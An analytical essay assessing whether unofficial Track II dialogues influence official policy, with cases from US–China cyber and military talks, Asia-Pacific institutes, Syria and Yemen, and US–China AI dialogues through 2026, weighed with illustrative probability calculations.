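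The agreement therefore reached step four of the five-step scale, where officials act, and lasted perhaps two or three years. The smaller commitments produced some results. The two governments took almost nine months to set up a shared email address for reporting incidents, and commentators mocked them for it. Chinese participants said the address had handled more than 2,000 incidents by January 2017, mostly fake websites, website flaws and networks of infected computers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) treats this as a sign that both the official and the unofficial talks were worthwhile.

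### Hacking and nuclear command

The dialogue made the least progress on military hacking. In 2017 the Americans asked about articles about it in Chinese military journals, and the Chinese side told them to read only official documents, which contain nothing useful on the subject.

The greatest danger concerns the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. A hacker who breaks in to read messages looks much the same as one who plans to block them, so the victim may assume the worst. The formula for retaliation, sN − D (surviving warheads minus those the defences stop), assumes that every surviving warhead receives the order to fire. If the order reaches only a share c of them, the number that get through becomes

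csN − D

In the invented example used for the nuclear dialogues, a country with 200 warheads could land ten in retaliation. If hackers blocked half its launch orders, it would land none, while a country with 1,500 warheads would still land 65 after the same attack. A country with a small arsenal therefore has more to fear from an intruder in its command system, and more reason to fire early if it finds one during a crisis.

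American and Chinese experts, including George Perkovich in Washington and Lu Chuanying in Shanghai, published a joint study of this problem in 2021. Officials could use such work, since both militaries would find it awkward to describe their own networks to each other. But neither government appears to have adopted a public rule against such intrusions, so the study is an example of step one, where a dialogue produces something.

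### Reopening the military channels

In August 2022, US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling phone calls between regional commanders, annual policy talks between the two defence ministries, and meetings on safety at sea. Military contact remained very limited for more than a year.

American officials floated ideas in Track II dialogues about what renewed military talks might look like, at what level they should take place, and what they should cover, according to Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council. "And then we took it back into the formal channels", she says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report of September 2026. The officials negotiated there, and Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

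Beran's account is strong evidence of what her own side did, because she was responsible for the policy. But she is speaking as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues, so she has an interest in showing that they work. She does not name the dialogue or its participants, or say how the Chinese side responded. No other official appears to have confirmed her account in public. Secrecy would explain that, since a test of this kind is only useful if people do not talk about it, but it would also make an exaggeration hard to detect.

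The terms agreed at Woodside suggest that the unofficial meetings changed little. The presidents restored high-level contact and the three channels that China had cancelled, which officials could have proposed without those meetings. Officials might have learned something from the meetings about order and timing, such as whether Beijing would accept calls between commanders before a meeting of ministers, but that would be a process contribution.

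The two governments had other reasons to agree that autumn. China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since 2018, when he ran the military's equipment department. Beijing cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting with the American defense secretary in June 2023, and it dismissed Li that October. Both governments also wanted the summit to succeed, and their senior officials were meeting regularly to prepare for it, so the White House could have tested its ideas directly with Chinese officials. The channels would very probably have reopened around the same time without the Track II meetings.

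The restored military channels continued after the official nuclear talks stopped. The two sides discussed safety at sea in Hawaii in April 2024. China suspended the nuclear talks that July over US arms sales to Taiwan, but the two sides' regional commanders still spoke in September.

### Testimony against matching content

The evidence in the two cases is of different kinds. For the cyber agreement there is a match between what experts discussed and what presidents signed, with no witness to connect them. For the military channels there is a witness, but no record of the meetings. The usual way to weigh such evidence is to ask how much more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false:

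odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose that, before looking at either case, we gave a 20 per cent chance that the officials had used the unofficial talks to prepare the agreement. A matching list of cyber subjects would be 95 per cent likely if they had, but perhaps 80 per cent likely if they had not, because the subjects were obvious. The match therefore raises the chance only to about 23 per cent. Lewis's omission of the dialogue lowers it. If he would have left the dialogue out 30 per cent of the time when it mattered and 90 per cent when it did not, the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

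If an official would publicly describe such a test half the time when it had happened and 5 per cent of the time when it had not, Beran's testimony raises the odds that it happened in the military channels from 0.25 to 2.5, a 71 per cent chance. These inputs are all guesses. Someone more suspicious of her new job could reasonably double the 5 per cent, which would lower the result to 56 per cent, but her testimony would still be much stronger evidence than the matching list.

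The 71 per cent is the chance that officials used the dialogues as Beran describes. It is harder to establish whether using them changed anything. To show that it did, she would have to name something the White House proposed, dropped or delayed because of a Chinese reaction in one of those meetings. The Chinese participants could also say whether they reported her ideas to the Chinese military. Researchers can start requesting records from the Biden White House in January 2030, but the classified ones will probably stay closed for much longer.

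## What blocks transfer, and when dialogues do harm

The Biden administration officials who used unofficial meetings to test ideas for new military talks could report the reactions to the White House themselves. Most dialogues include nobody who can do this, and their results can stop at any of the five steps between the meeting and a lasting policy.

A proposal's chance of getting past all five steps is the product of its chances at each one. If each chance is 60 per cent, the total is only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). If four of the steps have an 80 per cent chance and one has 10 per cent, the total is about 4 per cent. Raising the weak step to 20 per cent doubles that total, while raising one of the others to 90 per cent increases it by only an eighth. These invented figures illustrate why an organiser should find out where proposals like hers usually stop.

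### Learning only the easy lessons

Some dialogues fail at the first step because participants learn little about the subjects that divide them. Dilek (2021), in *Rethinking the role of track two diplomacy in conflict resolution*, studied a programme that took Turkish and Kurdish participants abroad to learn from other countries' peace processes. They accepted practical lessons about running a negotiation, but they partly fitted what they heard about disarming fighters and dealing with past crimes to what they already believed. Both subjects remained controversial throughout Turkey's own peace process.

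Dialogue participants can draw opposite lessons from the same foreign example. The Irish Republican Army finished disarming in 2005, seven years after the Northern Ireland peace agreement. A Kurdish visitor could conclude that disarmament can wait, while a Turkish visitor could conclude that waiting prolongs the danger. If the two wrote a joint proposal, it would probably cover agendas and timetables but leave out weapons.

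### Confidentiality and proof

Problem-solving workshops give members of divided societies a "relatively confidential atmosphere" (Chataway 2002, *The Problem of Transfer from Confidential Interactive Problem‐Solving*). People speak more freely when nobody will quote them, but the same secrecy makes their conclusions hard to pass on. Chataway asks in the paper's subtitle what the facilitator's role should be.

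The Syrian experts who sent recommendations to the UN envoy removed every reference to who had said what. This protected the participants but withheld much of the information that officials could have used. If people close to both sides accept a plan, a deal may be possible, but officials cannot tell who supports it without the names. A facilitator could tell them privately that, for example, a general with links to the army staff supports the plan. The officials would then have to trust the facilitator, who has an interest in making the workshop look important.

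Secrecy also prevents anyone from proving afterwards how a dialogue affected official talks. Donors want that proof, and one person Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed about Yemen and Syria described this demand as a risk in itself. Some participants are outside the official talks because they challenge powerful people, and evidence of their influence would identify them.

Randa Slim, who moderates a Middle Eastern dialogue, separates its ideas from the people involved. She explains in The Washington Diplomat's *Track II Diplomacy Practitioner Creates Space to Open Up Dialogue* that her group posts public memos and places its ideas in opinion articles. This works for ideas that are persuasive on their own, but less well for those whose main appeal is that an enemy has agreed to them.

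Participants who speak openly can suffer for it. An interviewee in the Yemen and Syria study said women who took part were being "socially executed", and others described online campaigns against participants. Organisers also worry that someone who returns with a new opinion will lose influence at home, because colleagues will think the other side has fooled her. The Syrian evidence supports this only indirectly, since critics attacked people for attending, whether or not their opinions had changed. Some participants had little influence to lose. One interviewee called those in the earlier Syrian initiatives "low-hanging fruit in the diaspora", chosen because they spoke English.

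### Access against independence

Organisers can get officials' attention by staying close to them, but may then be less able to criticise them. The political scientist Herman Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 essay on ASEAN-ISIS, the network of Southeast Asian institutes whose proposal helped to create the region's security forum (reprinted in Ball and Kwa, *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*, 2010). Close links with governments gave the institutes privileged information and a direct route to foreign ministers, but weakened their capacity for criticism, particularly after government agencies joined the network.

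In July 1997 Hun Sen seized full power in Cambodia, just before the country was due to join ASEAN. Some of the institutes drafted a statement criticising the coup. Others objected that it broke ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' affairs, and the network never issued it. Copies still reached some foreign ministers, so the idea got as far as step three, where officials take notice. The ministers, who had their own reasons to act, postponed Cambodia's entry within days of the coup. Suppressing the statement probably made little difference to policy, but it shows how far the institutes would go to avoid offending a government.

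CSCAP, the region's larger unofficial council, accepted a more serious restriction. Its founders wanted to discuss difficult subjects with China, including the dispute over Taiwan, one of the most dangerous in the region. China agreed to join on condition that the council never discussed Taiwan and had no Taiwanese member committee. In a 2009 postscript, Kraft reported that China still required a pre-approved list of the Taiwanese scholars who could attend the general conference. Staying silent on Taiwan kept the council close to governments, and Kraft conceded that this closeness had also brought results, since reports from its study groups had become background material for official meetings on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction.

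Experts often limit themselves even when governments don't require it. Ball and Kwa cite Sheldon Simon's finding that unofficial security specialists tend to keep to ideas they believe governments will accept.

An invented example shows why neither extreme does well.

| Who writes and delivers the paper | Chance officials read it | Chance it contains something they had not considered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
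| Insiders | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Independent critics | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Critics write, insiders deliver | 50% | 30% | 15% |

Kraft's remedy resembles the last row of the table. He wanted the institutes to work with activist networks, which he called Track 3. The activists could say what they liked, but their audience had little power to act on it. Kraft recognised the main difficulty, that government-run institutes will not want to deliver criticism of their own governments. An institute that did so regularly might also lose the access that made it useful, which would lower the 50 per cent figure in the table.

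Whether a dialogue looks independent also depends on who is judging it. Slim refuses US government money because she thinks it would make her work in the Middle East impossible, and a private American foundation pays for her dialogue instead. A Chinese or Russian host might see little difference between the two funders.

Participants from closed political systems have less choice in what they say. If they only repeat the official position, their superiors learn nothing new when they return. But a cautious delegate may still be listening. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation softened his position on missile defence within a year. An organiser who judged such delegates by their first speech would invite the wrong people.

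### How officials see unofficial talks

George Shultz, President Reagan's secretary of state, worried that private dialogues would confuse other governments about American policy. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) quotes him as saying that he more than once had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative. He came to value these dialogues after leaving office. Many people who praise Track II are former officials, and they may have thought less of it while in office.

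Shultz's doubts were common. According to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Chataway found that American officials' attitudes had not changed much almost twenty years after Joseph Montville's early work. Slim now reports understanding and appreciation of Track II in Washington. Opinion may have improved since Chataway's study, but officials are also likely to be polite to a practitioner they expect to meet again.

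There is less evidence from other countries. *Track two diplomacy from a track one perspective* (2007) surveyed Turkish diplomats about projects run by American and European organisations, then compared their views with those of American diplomats. Its starting point was that practitioners often assume officials welcome their help, though little research has tested this. The diplomats described both what such projects contribute and the problems they cause.

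Even officials who welcome unofficial dialogues can receive more material from them than they can read. Paffenholz and Hashem name 22 organisations running unofficial initiatives on Yemen or Syria, in a list they call incomplete. One interviewee doubted that the UN envoy for Yemen had the "interest or bandwidth" to absorb what these initiatives produced. An official working on the same war said their side depended completely on unofficial groups for access and expertise. Both could be right if the envoy's office used the groups for information but ignored their proposals.

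Another interviewee suggested that five organisations making the same recommendation at once would have more effect than five making it separately. Coordination would make the message clearer but not much more convincing, because an official who knew that the organisations had agreed on a text beforehand should treat it as one opinion.

### Leaders, staff and missing offices

The political obstacle at step four, where officials act, is usually the largest, and organisers can do least about it. Unofficial meetings between Americans and Iranians became more common during Mohammad Khatami's presidency, from 1997 to 2005, and covered subjects the two governments could not discuss directly. Suzanne DiMaggio, who has organised such meetings, writes in USIP's Iran Primer that they had limited effect on official policy, largely because of volatile politics. Her assessment is credible because, as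 an organiser, she has an interest in showing results.

Staff turnover in government can help or hinder transfer. *Outsourcing Diplomacy*, an article in a Columbia University journal, argues that when senior American diplomats leave, the junior officers who remain have little negotiating experience, which creates work for unofficial experts. It credits some of the openings with North Korea to meetings led by Leon Sigal, a former State Department official. But the diplomats who leave may also be the ones who read the experts' memos and knew whom to ask for advice.

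It also threatens step five, where a policy has to last. Founders Pledge suggests that American organisers invite people with links to both main parties, so that some of them still have access after an election. This takes little effort, but it only helps if the new government consults its own party's experts.

Sometimes no office has the job of receiving a proposal. RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute, argues that unofficial talks on Myanmar must be set up to feed into official channels, and even then expects only gradual change. A consultation body at least provides a recipient for proposals. *Transfer 2.0* looks at such bodies and other more formal ways of bringing outsiders into peace negotiations, including national dialogues and peace commissions. It compares how transfer worked in five of seven such arrangements, and argues that lessons from small workshops apply to them too.

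Having such a body does not ensure that anyone uses its advice. The UN envoy for Yemen had a group of Yemeni women as technical advisers at the Stockholm talks of December 2018. One interviewee in Paffenholz and Hashem's study said the women could take part in photo opportunities but were "not in the room" for meetings. A member of the group said the envoy met them every morning, and another attendee claimed that parts of the resulting roadmap came directly from their recommendations. These accounts are compatible, since advisers can see a mediator daily and never meet the warring parties. The study includes no text confirming the claim about the roadmap.

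A similar board of Syrian women did better in one respect, helping to secure nearly 30 per cent of the seats for women on the committee formed in 2019 to work on Syria's constitution. This influenced who took part in the process, but the committee did not produce a settlement. UN Women commissioned the study and helped to set up both groups, so the study's criticisms are somewhat more persuasive than its praise.

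Women's initiatives often had especially weak links to the main negotiations. Interviewees said organisers put women into separate projects and parties assumed women would talk only about women's rights. Much of the useful contact took place in corridors and coffee breaks, where men with connections could approach a negotiator but women often could not. Some proposed getting more women into the margins of official talks. Paffenholz and Hashem doubt that communication training would solve the problem, because the main obstacle is the attitude of the male negotiators.

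### False signals and propaganda

A dialogue can do harm if one side mistakes the other's private opinions for official positions, as the Palestinians did with the academics' draft at Oslo. People from states where nobody meets foreign officials without permission may be especially prone to this mistake, because they expect other countries to work the same way.

Meetings between former American officials and Russians during the war in Ukraine raised the same concern. In April 2023 some of the former officials met Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York. After one former official described such talks in an interview, a commentator in Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media* inferred from the official's odd remarks that the participants were not close to current policymakers. If Moscow thought otherwise, it would have misjudged what Washington might accept. The commentator also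 called the reaction of Ukraine's supporters "outsized", so even this critic did not think the danger was very great.

Founders Pledge proposes that organisers keep the relevant governments informed. This stops a ministry from being surprised, but it doesn't tell the foreign side how much authority the visitors have, and may even suggest that the ministry approves. Shultz's method of an official denial addresses the foreign side, but a government that was using a private channel would deny it too. There appears to be no published study of whether foreign governments believe such denials. It would also help if participants explained at the start of a meeting which officials they still talk to.

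Governments can also use the meetings for propaganda. *Unofficial meetings with Russian officials isn't diplomacy*, an opinion post by Pwn All The Things, argues that the Lavrov meeting encouraged a false Russian story that Washington refused to talk, when the two governments were in regular contact. The post does not show that the meeting led anyone to believe the story. Founders Pledge notes that states have tried to use unofficial dialogues to influence the peace movement, and also warns that a participant might exaggerate a military capability and so make an arms race worse.

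Founders Pledge's safeguards are to choose organisers who are hard to fool, to ask for evidence, and to mark unsupported claims in any briefing to officials. Marking claims is easy and sensible, but almost every claim about secret weapons programmes would be marked, so officials would learn little from it. Founders Pledge does not cite any test of these precautions, but the sponsors of the old US–China nuclear series have reports of its meetings that could be used for one. A researcher with access could list the factual claims participants made, check which were true, and see whether those offered with evidence proved true more often.

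### Leaks

Private talks among experts are an obvious place to collect intelligence. Founders Pledge points out that such spying can be useful, because a participant who reports everything to an intelligence service also carries the meeting's ideas into government quickly, as the KGB agent in the Pugwash study group may have done. That argument applies to views and proposals, but not to technical details that would help the other side build a weapon or defeat a defence.

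Organisers can warn participants that others may report what they say, or rule some topics out. Nobody seems to have measured how well warnings work, although organisers could test this fairly easily by running a simulated dialogue with invented secrets, warning half the participants, and counting how many secrets each group reveals. Ruling topics out is easier to enforce, but it can remove the subject that most needs discussion, as happened with Taiwan at CSCAP.

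In a civil war, a leak can endanger participants. A person who worked on security reform in Yemen said that crossing the wrong people in a dialogue could bring "instant damage". Paffenholz and Hashem recommend risk assessments and money for women's protection. These seem well worth funding, but their study does not compare projects with and without them. The risk assessments would also have to cover relatives, since some exiles said less because their families were still in Syria or Yemen.

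### When dialogue replaces negotiation

Governments can use unofficial talks to look busy without negotiating. One interviewee said that mediators treated unofficial initiatives on Syria as a checklist. Another called the presence of unofficial participants at the Yemen talks a ceremony "to satisfy the UN's way of doing things". If foreign donors accept consultation as a sign of progress, the warring parties face less pressure to make real progress.

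Competition with official talks is not always harmful. *Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia* examines two large Track 1.5 forums, the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore. It finds that such forums sometimes compete with official processes, but that some seem to encourage regional dialogue better than those processes do. Competition does harm only if governments would have negotiated without the forum, and a government that uses a forum as an excuse not to negotiate may never have intended to.

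The obvious safeguard is to stop the unofficial talks if official ones do not follow. The closest thing to a test is the 2019 suspension of the US–China nuclear series. China did not join official talks for another four years, though relations were also worsening for other reasons.

Organisers can instead change the purpose of the dialogue. Paffenholz and Hashem think it may be futile to keep aiming proposals at a stalled process. One of their interviewees had turned to think tanks and universities in the Gulf states, knowing that the governments there would be paying attention, and used the meetings for "taking the temperature" of those governments. The interviewee did not claim to have changed anyone's mind. People can also decline to take part. Some Syrians wondered whether sending suggestions to the constitutional committee would give it unearned legitimacy.

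## AI dialogues since 2019 and the official steps credited to them

American and Chinese experts began a regular unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold them again until September 2026. Even so, the AI dialogues have had official talks to feed into, which most of the unofficial initiatives on Yemen and Syria lacked.

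Four official steps cover subjects the dialogues had discussed: the 2024 talks, a presidential statement on nuclear weapons later that year, the attention to misuse of AI by non-state groups in 2026, and the new official dialogue with its channel for reporting incidents. A participant seems to have publicly credited the dialogues only for the nuclear statement. The case for the other three rests on dates and subject matter.

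### The channels

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run the 2019 series. Its American members include Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, and R. David Edelman, who worked there on technology. The two discussed the series in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast recorded that July at a United Nations conference on AI and security, where Edelman had just appeared on stage with his Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian. Hass describes the members as experts and former officials, which makes this a Track II dialogue in the strict sense.

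It is less clear who funds these meetings. The podcast's closing credits mention "a diverse array of funders" for Brookings as a whole without naming any. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, was a partner in the early rounds, and Tsinghua is a state university. Funding matters because most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from people who need sponsors for future ones.

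The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash, since most of the participants are scientists. The non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes them. The first four meetings took place in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. They publish a joint statement after each meeting, so anyone can compare their proposals with what governments later do, while the Brookings–Tsinghua group does more of its work in private.

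Other dialogues cover AI as part of a wider subject. The National Committee on U.S.–China Relations runs talks on the digital economy. CSIS, the American host of the old cyber dialogue, runs a dialogue on economics that includes AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.

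Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Any such count can go out of date unnoticed, because organisers start and end series without much publicity. It also overstates the number of separate groups if people like Sacks attend several of them, so an official who hears the same view from three dialogues may be hearing it from one set of participants.

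Participants describe similar benefits. Sacks says people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus, and that she hears a sense of "shared vulnerability" from both sides. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the CSIS series, compares the talks to a road map of how each side might react in different situations. Edelman argues that officials rely on outsiders because they cannot spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question themselves, and that they can deny any connection with the result. He says a Track II group may have better ideas than official negotiators, but does not claim that it ever has better access.

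The common ground has limits. According to KPBS, American officials worry more about hacking and losing control of AI, while Chinese officials think more about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow development of the most advanced systems, the idea was poorly received in China. Experts from the two countries can agree that both are vulnerable and still disagree about whether slowing down would protect them or just preserve an American lead.

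### The Geneva talks of May 2024

At their Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi also agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

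Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared it, so each side arrived with a different idea of its agenda and goals. He was working at Brookings at the time, so his knowledge is probably second-hand. He also has an interest in drawing this lesson, since dialogues like his offer careful preparation. But he was criticising an administration full of his former colleagues, which makes his judgement more believable.

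If Hass is right, the meeting is evidence against the dialogues' value as preparation for official talks. Brookings and Tsinghua had been meeting for almost five years by then. In January 2024, four months before Geneva, Hass and a colleague published a suggested agenda, which is step one of the five-step scale. There is no public sign that officials in both capitals took it up. If they had, they could have avoided a mismatch of agendas.

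Better preparation might not have helped much, though. Hass's explanation assumes that the governments wanted compatible things and didn't realize it. But China had a strong reason to bring up American limits on chip exports, which were holding back its AI companies, and the United States had no intention of relaxing them. The delegations could have agreed beforehand to leave chips out, but then Beijing would have had less reason to attend.

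Biden and Xi did not need private experts to tell them that AI was worth a meeting, though the dialogues might have made a process contribution by helping persuade them to hold the talks. AI had become a major subject for every government during 2023, after the public release of ChatGPT. Two weeks before Woodside, China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI from a summit in Britain.

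### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two men had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, has taken part in Track II talks on military AI. He says in the KPBS report that the Lima statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject. He knows first-hand that experts from both countries discussed this question for years before the presidents did, but he could not have observed whether the presidents would have failed to agree without those talks. In the report's own, more cautious wording, informal talks "helped tee up" the agreement.

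Shanahan does not name the dialogue, the Chinese participants, or anyone who briefed an official. Sarah Beran's account of the military channels has the same gaps, and both are praising a practice they take part in.

Track II is not needed to explain the American half of the statement. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised in October 2022 to keep a human "in the loop", and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. Press reports before the Woodside summit had predicted that Biden and Xi would make such a pledge there, a year before they made it in Lima. The change in Lima was therefore in China's position, or at least in its willingness to state it jointly with Washington. Shanahan knows the American side best, so a Chinese participant who could say when and to whom he recommended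 the pledge would be a much more useful witness.

China had other reasons to agree. The pledge required it to give up almost nothing, because no government is known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war, and China has less need to launch quickly because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Biden was about to leave office, and both sides had reason to want a result from the meeting. The dialogues may still have reassured Chinese officials that the American proposal was not a trick to make them reveal how their command system works. This is plausible because Chinese participants in the old nuclear series often worried about secrecy, but nobody has documented it.

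The case is weaker than the one for Pugwash and missile defence because China could read the American position on human control in a published document, whereas the missile defence argument was new to most of the Soviet scientists. The pledge reached step four of the scale, but the only evidence for the earlier steps, from the dialogues to Beijing, is one American's account.

### What the pledges cover

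The wording also suggests that the Lima text came from official policy, since it is a narrower version of what Washington had already promised on its own.

| Date | Who | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States, in its own nuclear policy | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
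| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US Treasury secretary | Military decisions involving AI, or at least major ones |
| November 2026 | Xi, in the Chinese account | AI in general |

The word "informing" covers the systems that warn a leader of an attack, and the 2024 text leaves it out. To see why that matters, suppose that f false alarms per decade are serious enough to reach a leader, and that the leader recognises a share h of them as false. The expected number of mistaken launches is then

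f(1 − h)

In an example with invented numbers, two such alarms occur each decade and a leader catches 99 per cent of them, which gives an average of 0.02 mistaken launches per decade. If AI filters all the evidence, so that the leader sees nothing that could contradict the machine, the leader might catch only 90 per cent, and the average would rise to 0.2. A human makes the decision in both cases, and both comply with the Lima statement, but the second is ten times as dangerous. If the dialogues' experts were discussing "this very topic" for years, they must have known this, so either their advice on it did not reach the governments or one of the governments would not accept it.

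Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). In the same interview, he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

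The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the last would let a general approve an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, makes the same point, and adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions only preventing risks and keeping the technology under human control, not limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes similar words from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Beijing could therefore say later that it had agreed only to a general principle.

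The military understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. Bessent also had a motive to make the result sound important, since he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of the president's trip to Asia.

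The 2024 principle has outlasted a change of American president, so it arguably reaches step five, but there has been no public test of whether either military acts differently because of it.

### Misuse by non-state groups

Trump and Xi announced at a summit in Beijing in the first half of 2026 that official AI talks would resume. In the July podcast, Hass and Edelman discussed what the talks should cover. Hass thought the most pressing subject was the use of AI in cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Edelman said both countries feared that terrorists or other non-state groups would use AI to hack or to make biological weapons, a fear he had heard from Chinese participants among others. He doubted that the presidents could discuss anything as sensitive as biology.

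The two governments could have picked up the concern from the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, but both had already signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and deliberate misuse as one source of the danger. Edelman himself mentions how much people were reading about AI and hacking that summer. The subject is also the easiest one for two rivals to choose, because neither has to give up anything of its own to keep weapons from terrorists. Any competent diplomat looking for a first topic would probably have found it without the meetings.

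The official agenda also matches the dialogue less closely than it first appears. The Chinese announcement of September 2026 mentions only "AI-related risks and benefits". Bessent's later description of the talks concentrated on accidents, testing and misunderstandings between the two governments. When he mentioned cyberattacks, in the CNBC interview, he alleged that Chinese AI models were used in them, rather than expressing a shared concern about third parties. The officials may well be discussing terrorists in private, but the public record does not clearly show that the governments chose the topic the dialogue is credited with giving them.

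Edelman's testimony is good evidence for a more modest claim, that Chinese participants now admit the technology is moving faster than their government can follow. An American official would find that useful because Beijing seldom says such things publicly. If Edelman or Hass passed it on, as they are well placed to do, it would count as information reaching step two.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

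Trade negotiators created the new official talks. China's commerce ministry said that He Lifeng, a vice-premier, and Bessent held the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, during an eighth round of trade consultations in New York (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*; Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round dealt with tariff cuts and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

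| Date in 2026 | Official step |
|---|---|
| First half of the year | Trump and Xi, in Beijing, announce that AI talks will resume |
| September | He and Bessent hold the first AI dialogue, in New York |
| 21 September | Chinese media report Bessent saying that the two sides have agreed on an incident line |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington, and the governments announce the dialogue and the channel |
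| 10 November | Bessent describes the plans to the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Date set for the next AI dialogue |

The presidents mainly confirmed what their trade officials had settled, since Bessent had described the hotline two days before Xi's state visit began, according to ifeng's report from Hong Kong, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The two governments then announced the result in different words. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American version calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety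 channel* (2026) reports, but the Chinese announcement does not use it.

None of this wording points to an unofficial source. The best match is the September 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which recommended that national safety authorities set up incident reporting, among other emergency measures. Chinese and Western scientists signed the statement, which came two years before the governments announced their channel. But officials already knew such arrangements well. China and the United States have both joined the 1986 convention that requires countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and their presidents agreed on a cyber hotline in 2015, so a government that feared an AI accident in a rival country would think of a hotline without outside advice.

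No participant appears to have claimed publicly that the channel came out of a dialogue. The closest thing to testimony is an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Soon after the summit, its writers talked to core participants in the US–China Track II talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. According to the article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the writers found people more optimistic than a few months earlier and thought a policy window had opened.

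The account also spoke to someone on the Chinese negotiating side, who said time had been very short and the governments planned to take up specific problems in November. It then suggested three subjects: common definitions and grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework with more countries involved. The article does not say who proposed which subject. The third is a standing Chinese position, so China probably did not need a Track II participant to suggest it. The article does show that participants can reach people close to the negotiators, which puts the case at step two at best.

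If an unofficial channel did influence Bessent and He, the economic dialogues are more likely to have done so than the Brookings–Tsinghua series. Trade officials are more likely to know people who attend talks on the digital economy than to know specialists in military AI. Bessent chose the National Committee, which runs such talks, as the audience for his November speech, though there the government was informing the organisers. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, he said that the two countries would set up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

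Before the September summit, the National Committee was also considering how to use whatever the two presidents said as a starting point, according to Beran, its incoming president, who said it would hold its next meeting within a couple of months. Sacks thought the most helpful thing the governments could do was to declare together that they needed to deal with AI safety and with cyber and biological risks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported on a Brookings discussion two weeks after the announcement, when the official dialogue already existed. Experts can influence how an official dialogue develops after it begins, but anyone checking for influence has to compare the dates of their advice with the dates of the official steps.

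### Less interest from Washington

Some Track II participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than earlier administrations did, and that this makes the work harder. Their accounts are reasonable evidence because several experts described the same problem, although KPBS does not name them and organisers usually want more official attention than they get. Kennedy made a related complaint on the record, saying that unofficial talks could gain time and lay the groundwork but could not fill the vacuum of leadership.

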